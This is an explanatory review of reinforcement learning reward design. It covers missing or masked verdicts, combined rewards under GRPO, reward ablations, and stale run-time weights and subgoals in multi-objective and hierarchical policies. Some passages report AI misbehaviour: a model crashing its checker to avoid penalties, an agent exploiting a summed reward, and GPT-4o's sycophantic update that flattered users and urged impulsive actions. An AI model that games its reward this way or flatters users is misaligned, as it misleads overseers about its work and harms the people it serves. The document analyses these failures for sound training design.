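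Masking applies only to failures on a fixed list of infrastructure errors, and the error has to be reported through a trusted channel that the model's output can't write to. Otherwise, the model could avoid a penalty by crashing the checker. A masked crash has an advantage of zero while a wrong answer has a negative advantage, so training would make crashes more common relative to wrong answers. The procedure also halts training if too many answers go without a verdict.

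The finished model solved 68.0% of the problems in RTLLM, a hardware benchmark, compared with 49.6% for the model it started from. That gain came from three stages of training, and no experiment isolates the contribution of masking.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, made a similar distinction for agents that work through dozens of steps. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday apps. An attempt earned 1 if the final state of the apps passed every test and 0 otherwise. It also scored 0 if the agent's code entered an infinite loop or used up its own memory. If the server killed an attempt because another one running beside it had used up the memory, the trainer removed the killed attempt before computing advantages.

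Before Pu and colleagues made the server reliable, their runs leveled off at about 47% of tasks completed. Similar recipes reached 73% to 74% afterward. This is the best available indication of how much such faults can matter, but the repair also reduced the number of lost attempts and how often the environment became corrupted, so one can't tell how much of the gain came from no longer scoring server faults as failures. Pu and colleagues did not record how many attempts they removed or run the comparison in which those attempts score zero.

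A second experiment, on software repair, gave a reward of −0.2 to attempts that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch, and 0 to patches that failed the tests. The difference is small, but dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge it. In a group of 16 attempts with 15 wrong patches and one timeout, the timeout gets an advantage of −3.87 and each wrong patch gets +0.26. This large penalty may be reasonable if the agent wasted its time, but if a slow machine caused the timeout, the update strongly discourages an attempt that might have succeeded.

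*ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains models inside existing agent programs such as Claude Code, each running in a temporary sandbox. When a sandbox fails to start or returns a connection error, the trainer excludes the attempt from both the advantage calculation and the update. The trainer also waits before collecting the record of an attempt, because the agent program can still be retrying requests in the background after it appears to have finished. Collecting the record too early would leave it incomplete, with no visible error.

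### What masking costs when failures are not random

These cases suggest that the system should fail closed when the answer ran and may have caused the missing verdict. If the fault occurred before the answer ran, or clearly came from elsewhere, it should retry the check and discard the answer if there is still no verdict. Timeouts are the hardest to classify because a slow program and an overloaded server can look identical. Retrying on an idle machine helps, since an infinite loop will time out again.

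Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is a heuristic. If they attribute a fault to the server when the policy caused it, a failure disappears and the group looks better than it was. The opposite mistake counts a server fault as a failed attempt. They know of no exact way to classify faults when the agent can run arbitrary code in the same environment as the server.

Even a correct classification leaves a bias if some kinds of answers lose their verdicts more often than others. Suppose the two timed-out solutions in the example used a slower but equally correct method, and an overloaded server tends to cut off slow programs. The slow method then makes up 25% of the assistant's answers, the fast one 25%, and wrong answers 50%. Applying the exponential update from the previous section with a step size of 1, and treating each kind of answer as a single choice, gives these new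 shares for the slow method:

- 44% if every check returns its verdict
- 16% if the trainer masks the timeouts
- 8% if it scores them as zero

Masking removes the direct penalty, but the slow method still becomes less likely because only the fast one gets a positive advantage. If this continues, the assistant will stop using a correct method that was never marked wrong. Masking can also make the model look more accurate than it is. If the timeouts had fallen on two wrong answers, masking would leave four successes out of six.

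In *ClawGym II*, the trainer discards a whole attempt if its record splits into too many branches. Such branching usually means that the model has fallen into repeated or failed generation. Discarding the attempt keeps corrupted records out of the update, but when the model's own behavior caused the repetition, it also leaves that behavior unpenalized.

Discarding tasks can distort a test score too. During the development of iCoder-27B, a limit on prompt length removed only a few training examples but dropped, without warning, more than two-thirds of the validation tasks from RealBench, another hardware benchmark. Until the agent raised the limit, the reported score covered only the tasks with the shortest prompts. A log of how many answers or tasks the system discards, broken down by type, would reveal such omissions. For training, Pu and colleagues suggest repeating the run with every discarded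 attempt scored as a failure, which would give an upper limit on the effect of discarding them.

### A reward function that returns nothing

Some missing rewards are deliberate. TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, lets a developer supply several reward functions. Its documentation page *RLOO Trainer* gives an example with one function for math problems and another for coding problems. Each returns 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and None, Python's value for "nothing", when the problem belongs to the other subject. None therefore means the function doesn't apply, which is different from any score.

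The example also contains an accidental missing reward. Its dataset labels the coding problems "code", but the coding function checks for "coding". Both functions return None for every coding problem, so answers to those problems never get a score.

If a trainer adds up only the rewards that are present, every answer to a coding problem gets a total of zero, and the task rewards have no effect, as in any tied group. RLOO, a method related to GRPO, subtracts the KL penalty from each reward before comparing the answers, so with the penalty on, the coding problems would only pull the model toward the reference model.

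## What happens when one of several rewards drops out?

If the developer in the TRL example had added a third function that rewards short answers, that function alone would have determined which solutions to the coding problems became more likely. Many developers combine rewards, usually as a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

An answer's total reward is the sum of wₖrₖ over all objectives, where rₖ is its score on objective k and wₖ is that objective's weight. When the scorer for one objective gives every answer the same score, its term adds the same constant to every total and no longer affects the ranking. The remaining terms still form a complete reward function, but for a different goal, and training moves toward that goal without raising an error.

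Suppose the coding assistant writes a long solution A that works and a short solution B that doesn't. Correctness has a weight of 0.8 and brevity a weight of 0.2.

| Solution | Correctness | Brevity | Total | Total if the correctness scorer returns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When both scorers work, A leads by 0.64. If the correctness scorer fails and returns zero for both solutions, B leads by 0.16. B would lead by the same amount if the broken scorer returned 1 for both, with totals of 0.84 for A and 1.00 for B. Recording a failed check as zero penalizes an answer only if other answers in its group still get real scores.

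The damage also depends on whether the objectives conflict. If A had been both the working solution and the shorter one, the brevity score would still have ranked it higher.

### Why a small weight offers little protection

The brevity score can do serious harm with only a fifth of the total weight because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as with the small style bonuses in the earlier example. With both scorers working, the two totals have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.32, which gives A an advantage of 1 and B an advantage of −1. After the failure, the mean is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.08, so A gets −1 and B gets 1. The gap between the totals is a quarter of its former size, but the update is just as large and in the opposite direction.

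Reducing brevity's weight from 0.2 to 0.02 would hardly change the update after the failure, because the division cancels any common scaling of the rewards. Without the division, A's advantage would go from 0.32 to −0.08, so the weight would still limit the push in the wrong direction.

The weight also matters in the KL-penalized optimum, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(R/β). Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability, β is 0.5, and brevity has a weight of 0.2. The best policy chooses A 78% of the time while both scorers work and 42% of the time after the correctness scorer fails. If brevity had a weight of 1, the failure would reduce A's share to 17%. But a small weight limits the damage only if it is small relative to β. With β = 0.1, A's share falls from 99.8% to 17% even when brevity has a weight of 0.2.

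Adding a KL penalty to GRPO doesn't fully restore this protection. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which shifts the balance between reward and penalty just as multiplying β by that standard deviation would. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.08, so the penalty has only a quarter of its previous weight relative to each point of reward.

A reward can also lose its influence gradually. If the weight of correctness is w and the weight of brevity stays at 0.2, A's lead is w − 0.16. A policy that always picks the higher total keeps choosing A as w falls from 0.8 to 0.16, then switches entirely to B. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyzes such jumps mathematically. They can occur when several actions are tied or nearly tied for best, because a tiny change in the reward can then change which one is best. Xu proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards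 a policy for spreading its probability over more answers, makes the policy change smoothly with the reward. The bonus also makes the policy choose inferior answers more often.

Xu also tested this sensitivity on a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model trained with separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Changing only the safety reward model caused large shifts in results on both safety and human-value benchmarks. Xu says only that the change to the reward model was slight, so it is hard to judge whether the shifts were disproportionate.

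### How the spread of a reward determines its influence

Even when every scorer works, the weights alone do not determine how much each reward matters. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AeSlides*, trained a language model to lay out presentation slides and derived a formula for the influence of each reward under GRPO:

A = Σₖ (σₖ / σ_R) × zₖ

In this formula, zₖ is the answer's distance from the group's mean on reward k, in standard deviations, σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k after weighting, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the total reward. A reward that varies a lot within the group therefore has a large coefficient. In the coding example, σₖ is 0.4 for correctness and 0.08 for brevity, while σ_R is 0.32. The coefficient of brevity is 0.25 at first and rises to 1 when correctness stops varying.

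Pan and colleagues simulated groups of eight answers with four rewards and found that one reward dominated the advantage once its standard deviation was about three times that of the others. The formula gives a similar result. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the dominant reward has a coefficient of 3/√12, or 0.87, and the others have 0.29 each. If the dominant reward then becomes constant, the other coefficients double to 0.58. The threefold figure comes from a simulation, and real rewards are often correlated, so it is only a rough guide to when one reward will dominate.

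A reward can also stop varying within a single group even when nothing is broken. In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini scored images of the slides, and about 30% of the groups of eight had no variation in reward. The trainer discarded those groups because it had no other reward to use. If the trainer had also rewarded brevity, brevity alone would have determined the updates for those groups. A log of each reward's standard deviation within groups would show this, but the average total reward could look normal.

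### Separate normalization and gates

GDPO, a variant of GRPO that Pan and colleagues adopted, normalizes each reward separately before adding them. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains a small model to call several tools in parallel, does the same and gives the normalized rewards weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25. In the coding example, this method with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 while both scorers work, and −0.2 if the correctness scorer fails. The update then still favors the broken solution, but it is only a third as large as the update when both scorers work.

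GDPO then normalizes again over the whole batch of prompts, which can remove this limit. If the correctness scorer fails on a few prompts, the others keep the batch's standard deviation high, so the misleading advantages stay small. If it fails on every prompt, all the advantages shrink together, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation scales them back up.

A gate offers a different kind of protection. Instead of adding the two scores, the developer can make the brevity bonus depend on correctness:

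R = correctness × (0.8 + 0.2 × brevity)

A then earns 0.84 and B earns 0. If the correctness scorer returns 0 for both, they tie at 0 and brevity has no effect. The gate doesn't help if the scorer fails by returning 1 for everything, because B would then win by 1.00 to 0.84. Pan and colleagues use a simple gate of this kind, which sets the whole reward to 0 when a slide's code is invalid or fails to render.

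*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, describes replacing a linear sum of rewards with a correctness gate after a search agent exploited the sum. Verma lists GDPO among the ideas that failed, but it helped in *AeSlides*, where human raters gave the model an average score of 3.56 with GDPO and 3.44 without it.

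### What happens to a quality that nobody rewards

Researchers often test a reward by training the model again without it, which is called an ablation. An ablation differs from a scorer failure halfway through a run because the model never learns from the missing reward. It shows what a model learns from the remaining rewards, but not how quickly the model would lose a skill it had already learned.

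Pan and colleagues removed each of their four rewards in turn. Each run used about 5,700 prompts, eight slides per prompt and a KL penalty. For each run, the table gives the result on the quality whose reward they removed.

| Removed reward | Before training | Trained with all four | Trained without this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect ratio (share of slides near 16:9, higher is better) | 36% | 85% | 39% |
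| Excessive whitespace (lower is better) | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.093 |
| Colliding elements (lower is better) | 0.126 | 0.072 | 0.200 |
| Visual imbalance (lower is better) | 1.545 | 1.111 | 2.289 |

In three of the four cases, the slides ended up worse on the unrewarded quality than before training. If the other rewards had not affected that quality, the KL penalty would have tended to keep it near its original level. Instead, the model apparently found ways to earn those rewards that made the quality worse. Removing a reward could also help another objective. Without the aspect-ratio reward, visual imbalance fell to 0.948, better than the 1.111 the model reached with all four rewards.

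The KL penalty can also drop out. When Pan and colleagues removed it, all four measures improved, and the share of slides near the right aspect ratio reached 95%. But the model had stopped using most of its designs and was filling in a few conservative templates. No reward measured variety, so only the KL penalty had preserved it, by keeping the model close to the original.

Xu reports a similar result from Fu and colleagues, who trained models only on whether their math answers were correct. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met every constraint in the prompt, such as a required format or length, fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. The model became worse at following these constraints even though following them rarely makes a math answer wrong.

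### Removing rewards for intermediate steps

Losing an auxiliary reward can also prevent a model from learning its main task. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions requiring up to six dependent tool calls, such as finding a flight, extracting its destination and looking up the weather there. A correct final answer earned 5 points. The model could earn another 5 for a valid format, for calls that matched each tool's schema (its definition of valid names and parameters), and for calls that ran without errors. When the researchers removed a reward, they redistributed its weight so the maximum total stayed the same.

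With all the rewards, the model answered 98.6% of the test questions correctly. It reached 71.3% without the reward for running calls, 63.6% without the schema reward and 66.2% without either. Accuracy fell much further on questions that needed two calls, from 97.9% to between 1.3% and 14.7%, and on those that needed five or six, from 90% to zero. All three versions with rewards removed did worse overall than an untrained Qwen3-8B with three worked examples in its prompt, which scored 79.6%.

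The model kept its main goal, since every run included the reward for the final answer, but it lost the rewards that distinguished one failed attempt from another. Before training, and without examples, the model answered none of the questions that needed two or more calls. Many groups of eight attempts would therefore have contained no correct answer, and the final-answer reward could not have distinguished between the attempts in those groups.

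This may also explain why the run with a reward for working calls but no schema reward did worse than the run with neither. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the model had learned to send most questions to a few "safe" tools that ran reliably but gave wrong answers. A correct answer was worth five times as much as a set of working calls. But when a group contains no correct answers, the correctness reward is the same for all of them, and after normalization the reward for working calls can have its full effect on training.

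### Removals that help one benchmark and hurt another

Other ablations show smaller and less consistent effects. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to use tools in 20 simulated services, including a bank and a calendar. Their reward has five parts: whether each call is valid (weight 0.5), whether the calls cover all the required steps (0.5), whether the model picked the right tools (0.2), whether it avoided excess calls (0.15) and whether it filled in the right values (0.1). They retrained the model leaving out each part in turn and tested it on three benchmarks of tool use.

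| Training reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| All five parts | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without valid calls | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without required steps | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without right tools | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without the limit on excess calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Without right values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |

A reward's weight was a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Removing the reward for the right tools lowered the score on BFCL Multi-Turn, which tests tool calls over several turns of conversation, by 6.0 points, while removing the much more heavily weighted reward for required steps lowered it by 2.4. Removing the reward for valid calls raised the score on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, by 2.1 points. Removing the reward for the right values raised the BFCL Multi-Turn score by 1.6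 points but lowered the τ²-bench score by 4.2. Abdelaziz and colleagues suggest that the model made calls more aggressively once no reward depended on the quality of the calls' arguments.

These differences may be partly chance. In another experiment, Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training data with a different model. The BFCL Multi-Turn score fell by 6.4 points, and they describe the results as within noise. By that standard, none of the five removals had a clear effect on this benchmark. The rewards also overlap. For example, the model has to call the right tool to get credit for completing a required step. If one reward is removed, the others can still provide some of the same information, which may be why no removal here was as damaging as those in *TIER*.

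Verma reports two more cases of removing rewards from the search agent. Training collapsed when the only reward was the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, but not when there were several rewards. Without rewards for behavior, the agent made excessive tool calls. Verma labels the ablations as proven, partial or still open, so some are stronger evidence than others.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

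A reward can also lose influence when a developer adds another one. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

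OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. User feedback can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The formula from *AeSlides* shows how this weakening could happen. A reward that acts alone has a coefficient of 1. Adding an unrelated reward with the same spread reduces that coefficient to 0.71, and adding one with three times the spread instead reduces it to 0.32, even if the developer doesn't change the original scorer or its weight. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights or say how it combines rewards, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

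The evidence for the cause is also limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an ablation of the new reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI thinks the combination may have contributed to sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't detect the problem. The company had no specific evaluation for sycophancy, and its trial with a small number of users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. A model that had learned to earn those ratings would tend to do well in such a trial. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users.

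### Kimi's delegation bonus

Some rewards are meant to disappear. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its model *Kimi K2.5* (2026) to act as an orchestrator that runs subagents in parallel. The formula in Kimi's announcement has three terms:

R = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The orchestrator's reward has three terms. The first rewards it for creating subagents, to counter what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. The second depends on how many subagents finish their work, which discourages the orchestrator from creating ones that accomplish nothing. The third measures success on the whole task. According to Kimi's announcement, training encourages parallel work early on and gradually shifts toward task success.

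Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reports that Moonshot eventually reduces both bonus weights to zero so that the final orchestrator can't gain reward by creating needless subagents. Zhang warns that an orchestrator can stop delegating altogether as the bonuses shrink, and recommends reducing them in stages instead of abruptly. Moonshot has not published its schedule for reducing them, and Zhang cites no experiment that compares gradual and abrupt removal.

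The warning is plausible because such a collapse is hard to reverse. Suppose the orchestrator delegates in 5% of its attempts, and the trainer samples a group of eight attempts per task. About 34% of groups then contain at least one attempt with delegation, so the task reward can still show whether delegating helps. If the rate falls to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups do. Even if delegation would improve the results, the model then tries it too rarely to learn this.

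*ParaVT* (2026) trains models to use tools in parallel when answering questions about videos. In an early run with no penalty for skipping the tools, the average number of tool calls fell from 2.5 to zero by the seventh training step. Adding a penalty preserved the calls, although the model still often got their format wrong. Tool use never earned a bonus that later faded, so the run shows only that a model can abandon a useful action within a few updates.

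Fading out the delegation bonus slowly gives the task reward time to reinforce delegation, but only if delegation improves the results. The bonus's effect may also fade less gradually than its weight. If a trainer divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation and all the attempts in a group earn the same task reward, a delegation bonus of 0.01 affects training almost as much as a bonus of 1. In such groups, the effect stays close to full strength until the bonus is nearly zero, then disappears.

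## What does a policy do when its run-time weights or subgoals are missing or old?

The reward weights in the previous section act only during training. A preference-conditioned policy also takes a weight vector w as input whenever it acts, and chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s, w). A user or another model can therefore change the balance between objectives without retraining the policy. A policy can also take a subgoal as input, such as a position for a robot to reach next. Either input may be missing or out of date when the policy acts.

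### One network for every weighting

A weight vector normally consists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. At the start of each training episode, the trainer draws a random weight vector and gives it to the policy. The trainer then uses the same vector to combine the objectives' advantages into one number, so training reinforces actions that were good under those weights.

The idea grew out of work on objectives whose importance changes over time. In 2005, Natarajan and Tadepalli studied small problems in which an agent saved a policy for each set of weights and, when the weights changed, resumed from the saved policy that best suited the new ones. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Abels, Roijers and colleagues replaced the saved policies with one neural network that takes the weights as an input. A network trained only on the current weights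 tends to forget how to act under earlier ones, so they trained it on each stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with a randomly chosen earlier set.

The test was a game in which a cart mines two kinds of ore and sells them at changing prices. When prices shifted steadily, a comparison network without access to the weights settled on one behavior for all of them. Over the last 250,000 steps, it fell short of the best possible result by an average of 0.258 per episode, compared with 0.069 for the network with access to the weights.

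Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, trained one network for all possible weights. When their method updates its estimates for one weight vector, it can use good behavior it discovered under another. If nobody supplies the weights for a new task, it can also infer them from the combined reward alone, in few attempts. This could help when a weight vector goes missing, but only if something still returns a reward at run time.

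### What a stale weight vector costs

The cost of acting on old weights is

cost = w · (J_best − J_chosen)

Here w is the true weight vector, J_best lists the returns on each objective from the best behavior for those weights, and J_chosen lists the returns from the behavior the policy chose. The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results. Abels and colleagues score their agents with the same quantity, called regret.

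Suppose a robot has three movement behaviors, each with one return for speed and one for stability. The table shows each behavior's weighted total under three weight vectors.

| Behavior | Returns (speed, stability) | True weights (0.2, 0.8) | Stale weights (0.9, 0.1) | Equal weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 2.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| B | (2, 8) | 6.8 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| C | (7, 6) | 6.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 |

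With the true weights, the policy chooses B, which scores 6.8. With the stale weights, it chooses A, which scores only 2.0 under the true weights, 4.8 less than B. With equal weights as a default, it chooses C, which scores 6.2 under the true weights, 0.6 less than B.

The loss from stale weights rises in steps as they move away from the true ones. The policy chooses B when the weight on speed is below 0.29, C between 0.29 and 0.67, and A above that. A stale speed weight of 0.28 would cause no loss here, while 0.30 would cause a loss of 0.6 and anything above 0.67 would cause the full loss of 4.8. The mining game has seven such regions, each with its own best behavior.

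These jumps come from combining the objectives in a weighted sum. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) analyzes a smooth nonlinear combination and proves that each weight vector then has a single best set of returns, which changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights. Slightly old weights would then produce only slightly different returns. The proof covers the ideal policy in problems small enough to solve with a table, so a trained network's returns could still jump.

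### When no weights arrive

A neural network needs a number in every input slot, so when the weights don't arrive, the software has to supply something. Zeros are easy to supply but meaningless as weights, because with (0, 0) every behavior has a total of zero and none is better than another. The vector also lies outside the training data, where the weights always added up to 1. Adding it to that data wouldn't help by itself, because the trainer would multiply every advantage by zero and the policy would learn nothing from the reward. The network would still output an action at run time, but its training gives no reason to expect a sensible one.

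Equal weights are easier to justify. If a policy must commit to one behavior without knowing the weights, its expected total is the sum of that behavior's returns, weighted by the average weight vector. When all weight vectors are equally likely, that average weights every objective equally, so equal weights are the best available guess. If users usually care more about stability, the average of their past weights would be a better default.

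A default also works better when a good compromise, such as C, exists. Without C, the robot's two remaining behaviors would tie at 5.0 under equal weights, so the policy might choose B and lose nothing, or choose A and lose 4.8.

The software could also keep using the last weights that arrived. Suppose these were (0.9, 0.1), and the true weights have since changed to (0.2, 0.8) with probability p. Keeping the old weights loses 4.8p on average. Switching to the default of equal weights loses 0.6 if the weights have changed and 2.1 if they haven't. The default is better once p exceeds one-third, so a developer needs to know how quickly the weights usually change.

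### Do these policies follow their weights?

The calculations so far assume the policy chooses the best behavior for whatever weights it reads. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) checked how closely such policies follow their weights in three games. They gave each policy 30 evenly spaced weight vectors and measured the rank correlation between each objective's weight and the return on that objective. A correlation of 1 means a higher weight always brought a higher return, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

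| Game | Objective | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eating other snakes' remains | −0.66 |
| Team battle game | Gaining experience | 0.74 |
| Team battle game | Avoiding death | 0.52 |
| Team battle game | Destroying towers | 0.06 |

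The policy in the battle game hardly responded to the weight on towers, so an outdated value would make little difference. In Snake, raising the weight on eating remains reduced how much the snake ate. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design, because eating remains added only 0.01 points while a collision subtracted 1 point. Such failures may not show up in standard scores, which measure the quality of the available behaviors but not whether the right weights produce them. On one common score, an ordinary policy that ignored the weights did better than the preference-conditioned one in both Snake and the battle game.

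The same researchers changed the weights halfway through one game of Tetris, from an even split between combos and fast drops to rotation alone. After a short delay, which they attribute to the network's memory of earlier steps, the policy began rotating pieces much more often. Even an up-to-date weight vector may therefore take a moment to have its full effect.

A weight can also affect objectives it isn't supposed to control. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots to walk with five adjustable style objectives, including arm swing, step width and energy use. In one simulator, combining the rewards before computing advantages, rather than after, made each style respond about twice as strongly to its own weight, but it also made the other styles change about two and a half times as much. So an outdated weight on arm swing could also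 alter the robot's step width.

In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ambadkar and colleagues attribute most failures of preference-conditioned training to early combination. They found that the advantages of different objectives partly canceled when added together, losing 50% to 65% of their size at every update. Huang and colleagues' results only partly support this. Later combination gave cleaner control in both of their humanoid simulators, but early combination produced the wider range of good behavior in one of them. Huang and colleagues left weights outside the training range, and weights that change during use, to future work.

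### How relabeling narrows the weights seen in training

A policy may also respond badly because its training covered only part of the weight space, which can result from a technique for saving data. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason point out in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that many algorithms use data collected under one weight vector only to train for that vector. They proposed relabeling the data with the trade-off the agent actually achieved, as if someone had requested it.

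*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) explains how hindsight relabeling can go wrong. Suppose a one-legged hopping robot, asked to balance speed against energy use, shuffles forward briefly and falls. Relabeling records the shuffle as if its balance of speed and energy use had been the one requested. If most episodes end this way, the training data contain many examples of a few accidental trade-offs and few examples of any others.

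Bonin and colleagues tested relabeling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. Relabeling harmed performance in 19 of the 36 combinations and improved it in one. In the harmed cases, the policy earned less than 90% as much as an ordinary policy on an average of 69% of the weight space. A user who requested one of those weightings would get poor results even though the weight vector was valid and current.

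Their remedy blends the two vectors, using three parts requested weights to one part achieved weights. If the request was (0.5, 0.5) and the robot achieved (0.9, 0.1), training uses (0.6, 0.4). This cut the poorly served share from 69% to 6% and returned 16 of the 19 harmed cases to normal. In the one setting where they varied the amount of relabeling, relabeling half the data did no harm, relabeling three-quarters did moderate harm, and relabeling everything made performance collapse. These results cover only simulated movement tasks with two or three objectives.

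### A weight adjuster on a four-legged robot

In some systems, a second model supplies the weights. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to carry two loose, stacked boxes on a flat board without raised edges. They trained a base policy with random weights on movement and payload stability. They then froze it and trained a second network, the weight adjuster, to choose the weights using only the sensors that measure the robot's own motion.

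The adjuster outputs two numbers of any size, which a function called softmax turns into positive weights that add up to 1. If a fault made the adjuster output two zeros, softmax would produce equal weights, which are a valid input to the base policy. But if the adjuster's message were lost and the software filled in zeros after the softmax step, the base policy would receive the meaningless vector (0, 0).

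The adjuster updates the weights every four control steps, or 0.08 seconds, and the base policy uses the same values between updates. On one trip over a steep slope, the weight given to the payload was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, between 0.5 and 0.7 as it began walking on flat ground, about 0.8 on the way up and about 0.9 on the way down. If the adjuster had stopped updating on the flat ground, the robot would have started its descent with too little emphasis on the payload.

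Keeping an old weight might still have been tolerable. In simulations with fixed weights, the robot often dropped its boxes when the payload weight was below 0.4, while values from 0.4 to 1 gave useful trade-offs. The weights on the slope stayed within that range, and an equal-weight default would too.

Namura and colleagues did not test what happens when the adjuster fails, but they compared it with fixed weights. The adjuster achieved an average success rate of 69.9% in simulation. The best fixed weights for each terrain and number of boxes achieved 73.8%, but the researchers selected them after seeing the results, which would not be possible for a robot in use. They also report that a single fixed weighting could be competitive overall, although a developer would have to test many candidates to find it. A carefully chosen default could therefore replace much of what the adjuster does in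 these conditions.

### Subgoals that outlive the policy they were meant for

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper policy gives a lower policy a subgoal every few steps, much as an orchestrator assigns work to other agents. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a widely known version called HIRO. Its subgoals are desired changes in the positions of the robot's body and limbs. At each step, the lower policy earns the reward

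r = −‖s + g − s′‖

where s is the position before the step, g is the subgoal, s′ is the position afterward and the bars denote distance. The reward is highest when the robot reaches the requested position.

Both policies learn at the same time, which makes old data misleading for the upper one. Suppose the upper policy once set a subgoal of moving the robot five meters forward, and the lower policy, still poorly trained, moved it only one. The stored record then links this subgoal with little progress. After more training, the lower policy may be able to move the robot all five meters, in which case the record no longer reflects what the subgoal would achieve.

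HIRO relabels such records. It tests ten candidate subgoals: the original, the change that occurred, and eight random variations on that change. For each one, it compares the recorded actions with those the current lower policy would take, and it keeps the candidate with the smallest total squared difference. In the example, it might replace "five meters forward" with "one meter forward", which better explains the old actions.

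Nachum and colleagues found that training without this correction could still work quite well, but the correction helped significantly on their two hardest tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot had to push a block aside or use it to cross a gap. They also tried training the lower policy first and then freezing it, which keeps the records from going out of date. This worked better than HIRO on a simple gathering task but worse on the harder navigation tasks, which needed a lower policy that could keep learning.

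Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, argue that relabeling corrects the stored record but updates the wrong subgoal. In the example, the upper policy learns the value of asking for one meter, but nothing direct about whether asking for five meters would now work, though it may need to make that choice again. In models trained with this correction, they found that only 27.9% of the relevant updates still applied to the original subgoal.

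Their alternative estimates the value of the original subgoal under the current lower policy. It relies on the environment still responding to each movement in the same way, even though the lower policy now chooses different movements. On the gap-crossing task, it succeeded in 32.8% of attempts, compared with 9.6% for their own implementation of HIRO. Nachum and colleagues reported 66% for HIRO on a task of the same name, using the best policy from each run, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Relabeling could also do serious harm. On one arm-reaching task, turning it off raised the success rate of Liu and Jing's method from 32.4% to 96.1%.

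### Running without the upper level

The closest evidence on what happens when an upper level is missing comes from robots that combine a slow reasoning model with a fast controller. The slow model's guidance is already old when it reaches the controller. According to *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026), the delay runs from the slow model's initial observation to the moment the fast model acts. *Libra-VLA* (2026) notes that this guidance falls further behind as the surroundings change.

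*When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of this delay in FiS-VLA, a robot model that normally refreshes its slow signal every four fast steps. Newer signals brought no measurable benefit over signals up to eight steps old (about 0.44 seconds at the measured speed). The signal drifted with age, but this barely affected the robot's actions. This result is weak evidence about guidance that is minutes old or tasks that change faster.

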